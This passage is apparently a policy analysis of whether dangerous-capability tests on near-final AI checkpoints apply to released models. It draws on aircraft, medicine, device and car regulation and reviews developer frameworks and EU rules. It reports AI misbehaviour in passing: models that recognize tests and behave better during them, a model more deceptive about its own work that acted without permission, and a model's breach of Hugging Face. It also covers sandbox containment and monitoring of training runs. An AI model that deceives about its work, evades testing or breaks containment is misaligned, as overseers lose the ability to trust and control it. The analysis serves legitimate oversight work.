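A failure should trigger a repeat of the slow study in the area where it occurred. Large gains in hacking are little reason to repeat a biology trial, unless the trial also depends on the model using tools. Staff should also read the transcripts whenever the released model completes a critical task that the checkpoint never completed. One such success doesn't prove a new ability, because a model that failed ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about 26%. The developer should check for refusals and signs that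 the model recognized the test before treating a large fall in score as reassuring.

A test that covers several areas needs more tasks in each one. With 125 tasks in each of five areas, an unchanged model would have an 80% chance of passing in each, but about a 67% chance of falling short in at least one. With about 215 tasks per area, it would pass all five about 77% of the time. That requires 2,150 runs across both versions, compared with the 840 attempts Anthropic made with one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a single software test. The main obstacle is probably a shortage of good hacking tasks, not computing power. Cybench has 40, so a developer would have to combine several sets or write new tasks.

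A developer that fails its bridging test a week before launch can avoid an eight-week delay without ignoring the result. It can release the checkpoint it already tested, if it has kept those weights and the checkpoint's safeguards are good enough. Or it can release the newer version with the safeguards that the next risk category would require. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it.

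## How regulated industries match tested prototypes to production articles

An AI developer can release the same checkpoint it tested, but makers of aircraft, medicines, medical devices and cars test a few articles and sell thousands of others. They always have to ask whether the two match, and their regulators have spent decades writing rules for when a test result applies to the articles sold.

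### Aircraft

In the United States, a company that designs an airliner needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and software. The certificate covers a design, so a test flight counts only if the aircraft that flew matches that design. In the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), *Statement of conformity* requires the company to submit a statement that each aircraft or part it presents for tests matches the design. The section on flight tests in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the company to show that the aircraft conforms before the flights begin.

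*Conformity Inspections for Type Certification Programs*, a paper by the industry associations GAMA and AIA, quotes another section that entitles the FAA to make any inspection or test it needs. The section also bars the company from changing anything on the aircraft between showing that it conforms and presenting it for the test, unless the FAA agrees.

British rules deal more explicitly with test articles that don't quite match. Under the Civil Aviation Authority's rule, *21.A.33 Inspections and tests*, a company lists every potential mismatch in its statement and explains why none will affect the test results. The guidance, *AMC 21.A.33 Inspections and tests*, requires an updated statement if the company alters the test article before the test. It also distinguishes development tests, which help engineers learn about a design, from certification tests, which count toward approval.

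OpenAI's tests of the near-final o1 would have counted as development tests in this scheme. In a later note on the scope of testing, OpenAI disclosed that the tested and released models differed, but it did not give a justification that anyone could check, which a conformity statement would also require.

After approving an aircraft design, the FAA grants a production certificate to a company whose quality system can reliably produce copies of it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

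Companies also change designs after approval. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The 2013 text of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the company to provide substantiating data for a major change. The company can approve a minor change before sending in any data if it uses a method the FAA has accepted. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything again, the company needs a new type certificate.

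The classes depend on how a change affects the aircraft, whereas several of the AI triggers in company frameworks depend on months elapsed or computing power used. However, someone has to judge a change's effect before it has been tested, and according to the FAA, the company that holds the certificate does this.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, meaning that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

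MCAS originally worked only at high speed, in conditions that passenger flights rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's Democratic staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), takes these figures from Boeing's internal documents.

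#### A safety assessment of an earlier version

The safety assessment did not keep up with changes to the software requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, described this in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing analyzed failures using Revision C of the requirements, which contained only high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in Revision D, during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

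Boeing had a reason for leaving the assessment alone. It considered high speed the critical condition for MCAS, so adding low speeds seemed to call for no revision. It also relied on pilots to correct a false activation within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would travel

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. But at that rate MCAS would have reached its old limit after about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to act. Reaching the new limit took about nine seconds. The redesign therefore replaced a safeguard in the software with one that depended on how fast the pilot responded.

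Boeing had evidence that four seconds was an optimistic response time. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never shared it with the FAA.

Boeing also assumed that several false activations in a row were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to balance after each. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX set off MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

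#### Who knew about the change

Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the wider operating range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version work in flight tests. The Transportation Department's inspector general partly supported this account. Courthouse News reported that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew about the revision, but the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they didn't. The inspector general also faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents that described the change, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

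The FAA had at first kept approval of a key stabilizer safety analysis, but in December 2016, three months before certification, it let Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf approve it instead. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing staff, similar to what Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Even so, the DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

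The 737 MAX case is weak support for the idea that AI needs only the kind of rules aviation has, because a late software change got past aviation's existing conformity statements and change classes.

The closest lesson for AI from the Boeing 737 MAX is that an unchanged part can become dangerous when something new starts to use it. Reviewers of a modified aircraft look at what has changed and what the change affects. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous model, so they fell outside that review, although the MCAS flight-control software now relied on one of them to move the tail. OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning when it pointed out that o1's base model was unchanged. A model's existing knowledge of software flaws might likewise become dangerous once late training makes the model reliable with hacking tools.

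Members of the review team recommended reversing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to assume a change affects the whole aircraft until it shows otherwise. They also wanted clearer definitions of "substantial", "affect" and "material", which much of the certification process depended on. AI frameworks also leave words of this kind undefined.

### Medicines

Drugmakers usually make clinical trial batches on a smaller scale than the batches they sell, and sometimes at a different factory. Repeating a trial that took years would be impractical, so regulators accept evidence from shorter tests that the two products behave alike. For a tablet this is normally a bioequivalence study, in which a few dozen volunteers take both versions. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two versions' drug levels in the blood has to fall between 80% and 125%. The European Medicines Agency's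 2010 guideline sets the usual minimum test batch at a tenth of production scale or 100,000 units, whichever is larger.

Biological medicines such as antibodies are harder to compare, because living cells make them and no laboratory method fully describes the result. The main guideline is ICH Q5E, adopted in 2004 by the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of regulators and drug companies. A company that changes its manufacturing process compares the products from before and after the change, starting with laboratory tests. It has to show that they are highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and that scientists know enough to predict that any remaining differences won't make the medicine less safe or effective. If the laboratory tests can't establish that, the company moves on to studies in animals or people.

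ICH Q5E also covers a situation much like that of a near-final checkpoint. When a company changes its manufacturing process late in development and plans no more clinical trials, it should compare the product before and after the change as thoroughly as it would for a medicine already on the market. By the same standard, an AI developer with no further slow studies planned would have to do more to justify late training than one that still plans some.

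A case from before the guideline shows that a modest change to a drug can harm patients. In 1998, the maker of Eprex, an anemia drug, stopped using a human protein to keep the drug stable and switched to a different ingredient. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Researchers have proposed several explanations, including chemicals that the new formula drew out of rubber syringe stoppers. The company could hardly have predicted the reaction from the ingredient list.

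US rules classify changes to drug manufacturing by their potential to harm the product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a major change before the company sells the altered drug. The company must notify the FDA of a moderate change and describe a minor one in its annual report.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers must validate a design by showing that the device meets users' needs in actual or simulated use. Until early 2026, the US rule required them to do this on initial production units, lots or batches, or their equivalents. When the FDA wrote that rule in 1996, it explained that companies couldn't use prototypes for final validation because the devices they sell are rarely the same as those from research and development.

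The FDA's new Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on February 2, 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485 by reference. Clause 7.3.7 of the standard requires companies to validate a design on "representative product", which includes initial production units, batches or their equivalents. Companies must also record why they chose the product they tested.

Anthropic also called an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.1 "representative". A device maker that used the word would have to record its reason, and inspectors could ask to see it.

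The FDA also regulates software that changes through training. Under a December 2022 law, a company can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods the company will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can retrain the model within it without a new application. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

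### Cars

Many countries approve cars under a 1958 United Nations agreement. A manufacturer submits a car that represents the type, and an approval authority has it tested. The manufacturer also needs a system for keeping later cars consistent with the tested one, which the agreement calls conformity of production. The authority can inspect both the system and the cars. To check production cars' emissions under UN Regulation No. 83, testers start with three vehicles picked at random from the production series and test more if the first results are inconclusive.

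Random selection prevents a manufacturer from presenting one specially prepared car and selling worse ones, but it doesn't help if every car behaves differently during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that made about 482,000 diesel cars do this. The software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running to recognize an official test, then ran the emissions controls in full. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

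Comparing test cars with production cars could not have exposed this, because both contained the same software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for an update. California's regulators then tested the updated cars and found their emissions were still too high. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017.

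AI developers face a version of this problem even though no one intended it, because a model that recognizes a test can behave better during it. Proving that the tested and released models match would not show whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.

### What carries over to AI

People who work on AI have also made these comparisons, but mostly to discuss whether companies should test before selling. When Anthropic announced its first safety policy in September 2023, it likened its commitments to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew on the FDA to propose oversight of large AI models in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. METR, by contrast, used its crash-test comparison to warn against relying on such tests alone.

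The four industries rely on similar tools for keeping a result valid after the test, and some suit AI better than others.

| Tool | In other industries | Equivalent for an AI model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen design | No changes between the conformity check and the test | Fixed weights, system prompt, tools and safeguards | Technically easy, but models change within weeks |
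| Conformity statement | Signed declaration listing and justifying any mismatch | A list in the system card of the version behind each result, with reasons why differences don't matter | Well, and at little cost |
| Change classification | Minor or major, by expected effect | A rule for when a new version needs new tests | Poorly without a test, because effects are hard to predict |
| Sampling from production | Cars picked at random from the line | Tests of the model through the same service that customers use | Unnecessary for the weights, useful for everything around them |

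The FAA certifies an aircraft's production system as well as its design because no two aircraft leave a factory exactly alike. AI developers mostly avoid this manufacturing variation because they can copy a model's weights without error and check the copy against a short digital fingerprint. If a developer releases the weights it tested, every customer gets the same ones.

The system prompt, filters and other parts of the product can still vary. A conformity statement for AI would therefore have to cover these settings as well as the weights, and sampling would have to use the same service as customers.

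Changes are harder to classify in AI than in these industries. An engineer can calculate fairly well how an extra 100 kilograms will affect an aircraft's takeoff distance, but nobody has a similar method for calculating how a week of instruction-following training will affect a model's hacking score. ICH Q5E depends on years of evidence about which laboratory measurements predict a medicine's effects in patients, while AI developers have much less evidence about which short tests predict the results of long ones.

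Automated AI tests are far cheaper than test flights or clinical trials. An aircraft maker classifies a change before testing it because repeating the whole test program for every change would be too expensive. An AI developer can often run a bridging test first and classify the change from the result. AI developers could therefore adopt the MAX reviewers' reversed burden of proof more cheaply than Boeing could.

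#### A test that is meant to find too much

The comparison partly fails because most tests of an aircraft or a medicine check that it performs well enough, while a dangerous capability test checks that a model is not too capable. If an aircraft or medicine test article outperforms the product, passing the test doesn't show that the product is good enough. The British guidance warns against test set-ups that cause this or that mask a possible failure. Testing a stronger version of a model overestimates the danger, which is the safer error.

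A helpful-only version is therefore useful, although an aviation inspector would reject the deliberate mismatch. The British approach still works if adjusted so that the developer lists each difference between the tested and released versions and explains why it couldn't have made the tested version look weaker. Removing refusal training meets this standard if it didn't damage the model's abilities, but a later improvement to instruction following doesn't, because the tested version lacked it.

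#### Keeping up with the pace of change

Aircraft regulators can insist on a frozen design because aircraft designs last for years. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and got it in March 2017. If AI models that change within weeks needed full reapproval after each change, companies would probably call every update minor.

The FDA's plans for AI-enabled devices come closest to solving this, because the company and the regulator agree on the limits before the changes happen. For a general-purpose model, such a plan might name the kinds of further training allowed, the bridging test to run after each update and the score that would trigger a full study. The limits would be harder to set than for a device that reads X-rays, which has one job and a known correct answer for each image. A general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody thought to test for when writing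 the plan.

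## What developers' own frameworks promise to test

When the FDA approves a change plan for a medical device, the company has to stay within the plan's limits. AI developers, by contrast, write their own safety frameworks and can revise them when they like. Outsiders can still use the frameworks to compare what a company said it would test with what it later reports in a system card.

### OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks

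OpenAI released o1 while its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in force. In the framework, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests before, during and after training, often enough to detect any "non-trivial capability change". It would run the same tests on versions with and without safety measures, and on copies fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. It could release a model only if the version with safety measures rated Medium or lower.

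OpenAI's framework did not mention the released weights. A test "after training" would normally cover the finished model, but OpenAI didn't define when training ends. Whether it kept its promise with o1 therefore depends on whether the late training caused a "non-trivial" change. OpenAI had blamed o1's low hacking scores on poor instruction following and then improved the model's instruction following, so the change is hard to call trivial. But the framework let OpenAI make that judgment, so outsiders had no clear rule to hold it to.

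On April 15, 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing, OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. This version names a clearer target for testing, the "deployment candidate model". The tests should approximate everything a capable attacker could get out of that model, so OpenAI uses the model's most powerful settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI accepts that this version may have to be a separate variant.

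OpenAI weakened its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. In 2023, it said without qualification that it would test copies fine-tuned for misuse. In 2025, it said the testing effort should match the access it expects attackers to have, and gave fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it will publish. The promise, which Steven Adler accused OpenAI of neglecting, may therefore no longer cover a model that customers can reach only through OpenAI's servers.

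Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, every covered model goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides in advance what score on each test would indicate that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. These slower tests are therefore optional. The section on testing has no rule for training done between the tests and the release.

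OpenAI can also apply the framework to a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This protection depends on good forecasts. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

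### When earlier results carry over

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers, among other releases, every frontier model the company plans to release externally and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it has fine-tuned, compressed or distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". If OpenAI can't tell whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

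The rule for updates is partly circular, because the duty to measure an update depends on the gain, but OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by measuring. OpenAI wrote in the same document that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before, so a short training run is not a good reason to expect a small gain.

Small updates can also add up. Suppose a model scores 52% on a hacking test, the developer's threshold is 70%, and five updates each add 4 points. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, it may never see a significant increase, even though the last version scores 72%. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier model an update should be compared with. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework handles this better, because the company compares new checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment.

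Under its current policy, Anthropic decides for itself which new models are "significantly more capable" and need an extra risk analysis. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. One of those revisions, in April, let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, welcomes the risk reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

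| Framework | Version covered | Timing | Who decides whether earlier results still apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Versions with and without safety measures, and copies fine-tuned for misuse; no mention of the released weights | Before, during and after training | No specific rule; OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The "deployment candidate model", through a low-refusal variant if necessary | Before release, or earlier if forecasts suggest severe risk | The Safety Advisory Group, where coverage is unclear |
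| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Checkpoints from a finished post-training run | After the run | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed | At release, with a general risk report every three to six months | Anthropic |

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the five criteria for choosing which dangerous capabilities to track. Those criteria concern the kind of harm, such as whether it would be severe and irreversible, and don't address which version of a model a company should test.

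In May 2026, OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which connects its practices to new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

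### What developers did in practice

OpenAI released o3 a day after publishing the 2025 framework. The company's own tests of the launch candidates largely matched that framework, although METR's results came from early checkpoints.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger the rules for the Critical level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and that the company would halt development until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

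On August 7, 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and evaluations met OpenAI's new security requirements, but that the company was keeping a significant number of other workloads paused until they did. OpenAI also said it would revise its framework to cover both training and deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating after further evaluations and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

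OpenAI therefore tested Astra early enough to act on the results, as supporters of early testing recommend. But it designated Astra Critical before publishing the update it had expected to finish first. Late training could not have raised Astra's rating, because Critical is the highest level. That training could still have made the safeguards inadequate, so OpenAI would need to check the safeguards on the version it releases.

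In November, OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, only High. It released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its program for advanced security work.

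OpenAI also dropped a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its test results. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. She said it was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission or turned to outside tools that might be unsafe.

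OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier. If OpenAI had assumed that the predecessor's results still applied, it would have missed both problems. The automated tests in the 2025 framework measure capability, so they might not have revealed the problems either. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and release later GPT-6 models from it, and those models will need their own tests.

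Anthropic's recent cards depend more on judgments about individual snapshots. Refusals were a good reason to test a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, but they don't explain why an earlier snapshot was adequate. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to publish the "scope of testing performed" for major releases. That wording doesn't clearly require the company to name the version behind each result, although it did so when it corrected the o1 card.

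### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, making a rigorous safety case hard to complete.

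The documentation covers three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training reduces the chance that the model learns to misbehave. For example, staff look for flawed training tasks that a model can cheat on.
- Containment keeps the model inside isolated environments, called sandboxes.
- Monitoring detects misbehavior while the run is under way.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the most detailed account of the review. After the training team writes its case, another employee looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI would also need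 a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermined the case.

The veto is a stronger check than the one in the 2025 framework, which lets OpenAI's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI and face the same commercial pressure as the staff who decide whether late training matters. OpenAI responds partly by making senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and including safety in their performance reviews.

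#### What the reviewers would be judging

Before a release, a developer can test the exact weights it plans to offer. Reviewers who approve further training are making a judgment about versions that don't exist yet. Suppose that they approve a run at checkpoint K and will review it again after a further period d. Let B be the highest level of capability that the containment and monitoring can handle. The approval is sound if

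s(K) + e + g(d) ≤ B,

where s(K) is the checkpoint's test score, e is the capability that elicitation may have missed, and g(d) is the most that training could add before the next review.

In a hypothetical case, the checkpoint scores 50%, the reviewers allow 8 points for weak elicitation, and the safeguards can handle 70%. That leaves a margin of 12 points. If training adds at most 4 points a week, the reviewers have to review the model again within three weeks. More frequent reviews make g(d) smaller, so each decision covers a smaller gap between the tested version and the next one. But they don't help if capability jumps between reviews.

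OpenAI wants staff to attack the sandbox repeatedly using checkpoints from the training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three*. A sandbox that contained one checkpoint may not contain a more capable one from the following week, so this test also has to be repeated as the model improves. Over the summer, while it held back its largest planned run, OpenAI had relied on even less direct evidence about how models would behave, gathered from smaller-scale training and tests.

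The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. A sound safety case for the last stretch of training would therefore not show that the finished model is safe to release. A model in training is exposed mainly to the company's own tasks and staff, but a released model may face users who try to misuse it.

By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and described how they fit with later decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances. OpenAI tests both the model and its safeguards at each stage. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least certain of the model's alignment, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. This structure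 addresses METR's objection that a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company. But a review before external deployment would still need to establish whether the tests covered the weights customers get.

### A threshold that post-training might not move

On December 1, 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

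OpenAI favors measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a passage of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better.

Perplexity suits pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but it is a poor way to compare a near-final checkpoint with a released model. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold could easily miss a gain like DeepSeek R1's over V3 in competition math. OpenAI proposes to combine perplexity with other evaluations, which would have to detect most of what post-training adds.

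Companies would also struggle to apply a shared threshold. Pachocki said that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and OpenAI's published figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

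## What codes of practice and statutes require to be tested

Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but laws in the European Union and three American states now bind the largest developers. The EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. California, New York and Illinois mainly require a developer to publish a safety framework and to report its risk assessments when it releases a model. The main testing provision of the EU's AI Act and the matching parts of California's law don't mention checkpoints, so how they apply to a near-final checkpoint depends on more general wording.

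The same example can be used for all four laws. In March 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue tests a checkpoint, which solves 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. The developer trains the model for three more weeks and releases it in late April with a new web-browsing tool, not knowing that the released version would solve 60%. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the duties in all four laws will have started by 2028.

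### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's testing duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce the risks. It doesn't specify which version to test. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret an EU law, adds that developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". The March test came before the release, so it meets the literal wording.

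The literal reading is harder to defend under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines treat the March checkpoint and the April release as one model, so the developer can claim that it tested "the model" in March. But the developer must also assess the risk continuously throughout the model's life, and the Commission suggests more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions", which surely include a release. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

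Only the Commission enforces these duties. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began on August 2, 2026, according to a notice in the Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is much more specific than the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets Article 55 in another adequate way.

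In the Code, "model" normally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The April release is both the most advanced version and the one that people will use. On a plain reading, the developer has to assess it, along with its helpful-only counterpart if one exists. This is close to what supporters of testing several versions want.

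However, a signatory doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and sets no limit on further training or on how far scores may move. The developer in the example could reasonably argue that its March tests of biological knowledge still apply, because late training adds little factual knowledge. But signatories have to test with tools equivalent to those they plan to offer, and the March checkpoint had no web browser. The developer would therefore probably have to rerun its hacking tests, even if it thought the extra training had changed nothing.

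#### A margin for later gains

The Code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", as well as weak elicitation and safeguards that might fail.

Suppose the developer has set its next risk tier at 65% on the hacking test. The March score is 15 points below that. If the developer allows 8 points for ability that its elicitation missed, 7 are left for gains in late training. The actual gain is 10, so the margin that looked adequate in March is too small by April. Without a second test, the developer would discover this only if it had estimated the late gain accurately.

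If the developer runs the test again and finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again.

#### Deadlines before and after release

The table sets out the main steps for the example.

| Time | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Before the large pretraining run, if it expects to pass 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this |
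| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release | Finish its safety framework |
| During training, including March | Run lighter tests at trigger points that it has set in advance, such as a date or an amount of computing power |
| Before the April release | Complete the full risk assessment, reusing the parts that are still appropriate |
| By the day of release | Give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model |
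| At least every six months afterwards, if the model is among its most capable | Update the report |

The report has to describe every version the developer will offer and justify the developer's judgment that the risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and compare test scores across versions. A developer that tested only the March checkpoint would have no other version's scores to compare, and the AI Office would at least ask about the omission.

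The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer acts in good faith and submits an interim report. The interim report must include the justification but can omit some test results. In the example, the AI Office might not see the hacking scores until well into May, after customers had used the model for weeks. The developer still has to finish the assessment before release, even if the full report is late.

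The Code is clearest about training after a release. A developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the original justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the new version. If this rule had applied in December 2024, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the training behind its improved o1 made a material difference and, if so, finish a new assessment before the December 17 launch. The developer would still make the first judgment itself, but would have to defend that judgment to a regulator.

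### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than one the regulator already knows about. Such a model doesn't need outside evaluators, a public summary or the routine six-month update. The developer has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model's scores on light benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error".
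- It knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A developer can't use this exception to carry results from March to April if it only put the March checkpoint through some tests. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its report already at the AI Office. The exception is more useful for a smaller model, or for a modest update to a product that customers already have.

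The benchmark condition can't work without its margin of error. Suppose that two versions are equally able and a developer compares them on k independent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, the chance that the newer one doesn't come out ahead on any of them is

(1/2)^k.

With five benchmarks, an equally safe model would have only about a 3% chance of passing under a strict reading. Suppose that each benchmark has 100 tasks, that both versions attempt the same ones, and that they disagree on 20% of them. With a margin of 8 points, an unchanged model would pass all five benchmarks more than 80% of the time, but a model that had really gained 10 points on the hacking benchmark would also pass that benchmark about a third of the time. An 8-point difference is also hard to call negligible. A developer needs more tasks to use a smaller margin without failing most unchanged models, and the Code sets no minimum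 number. It does require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors, which should count against a developer that relies on a small test.

### California's SB 53

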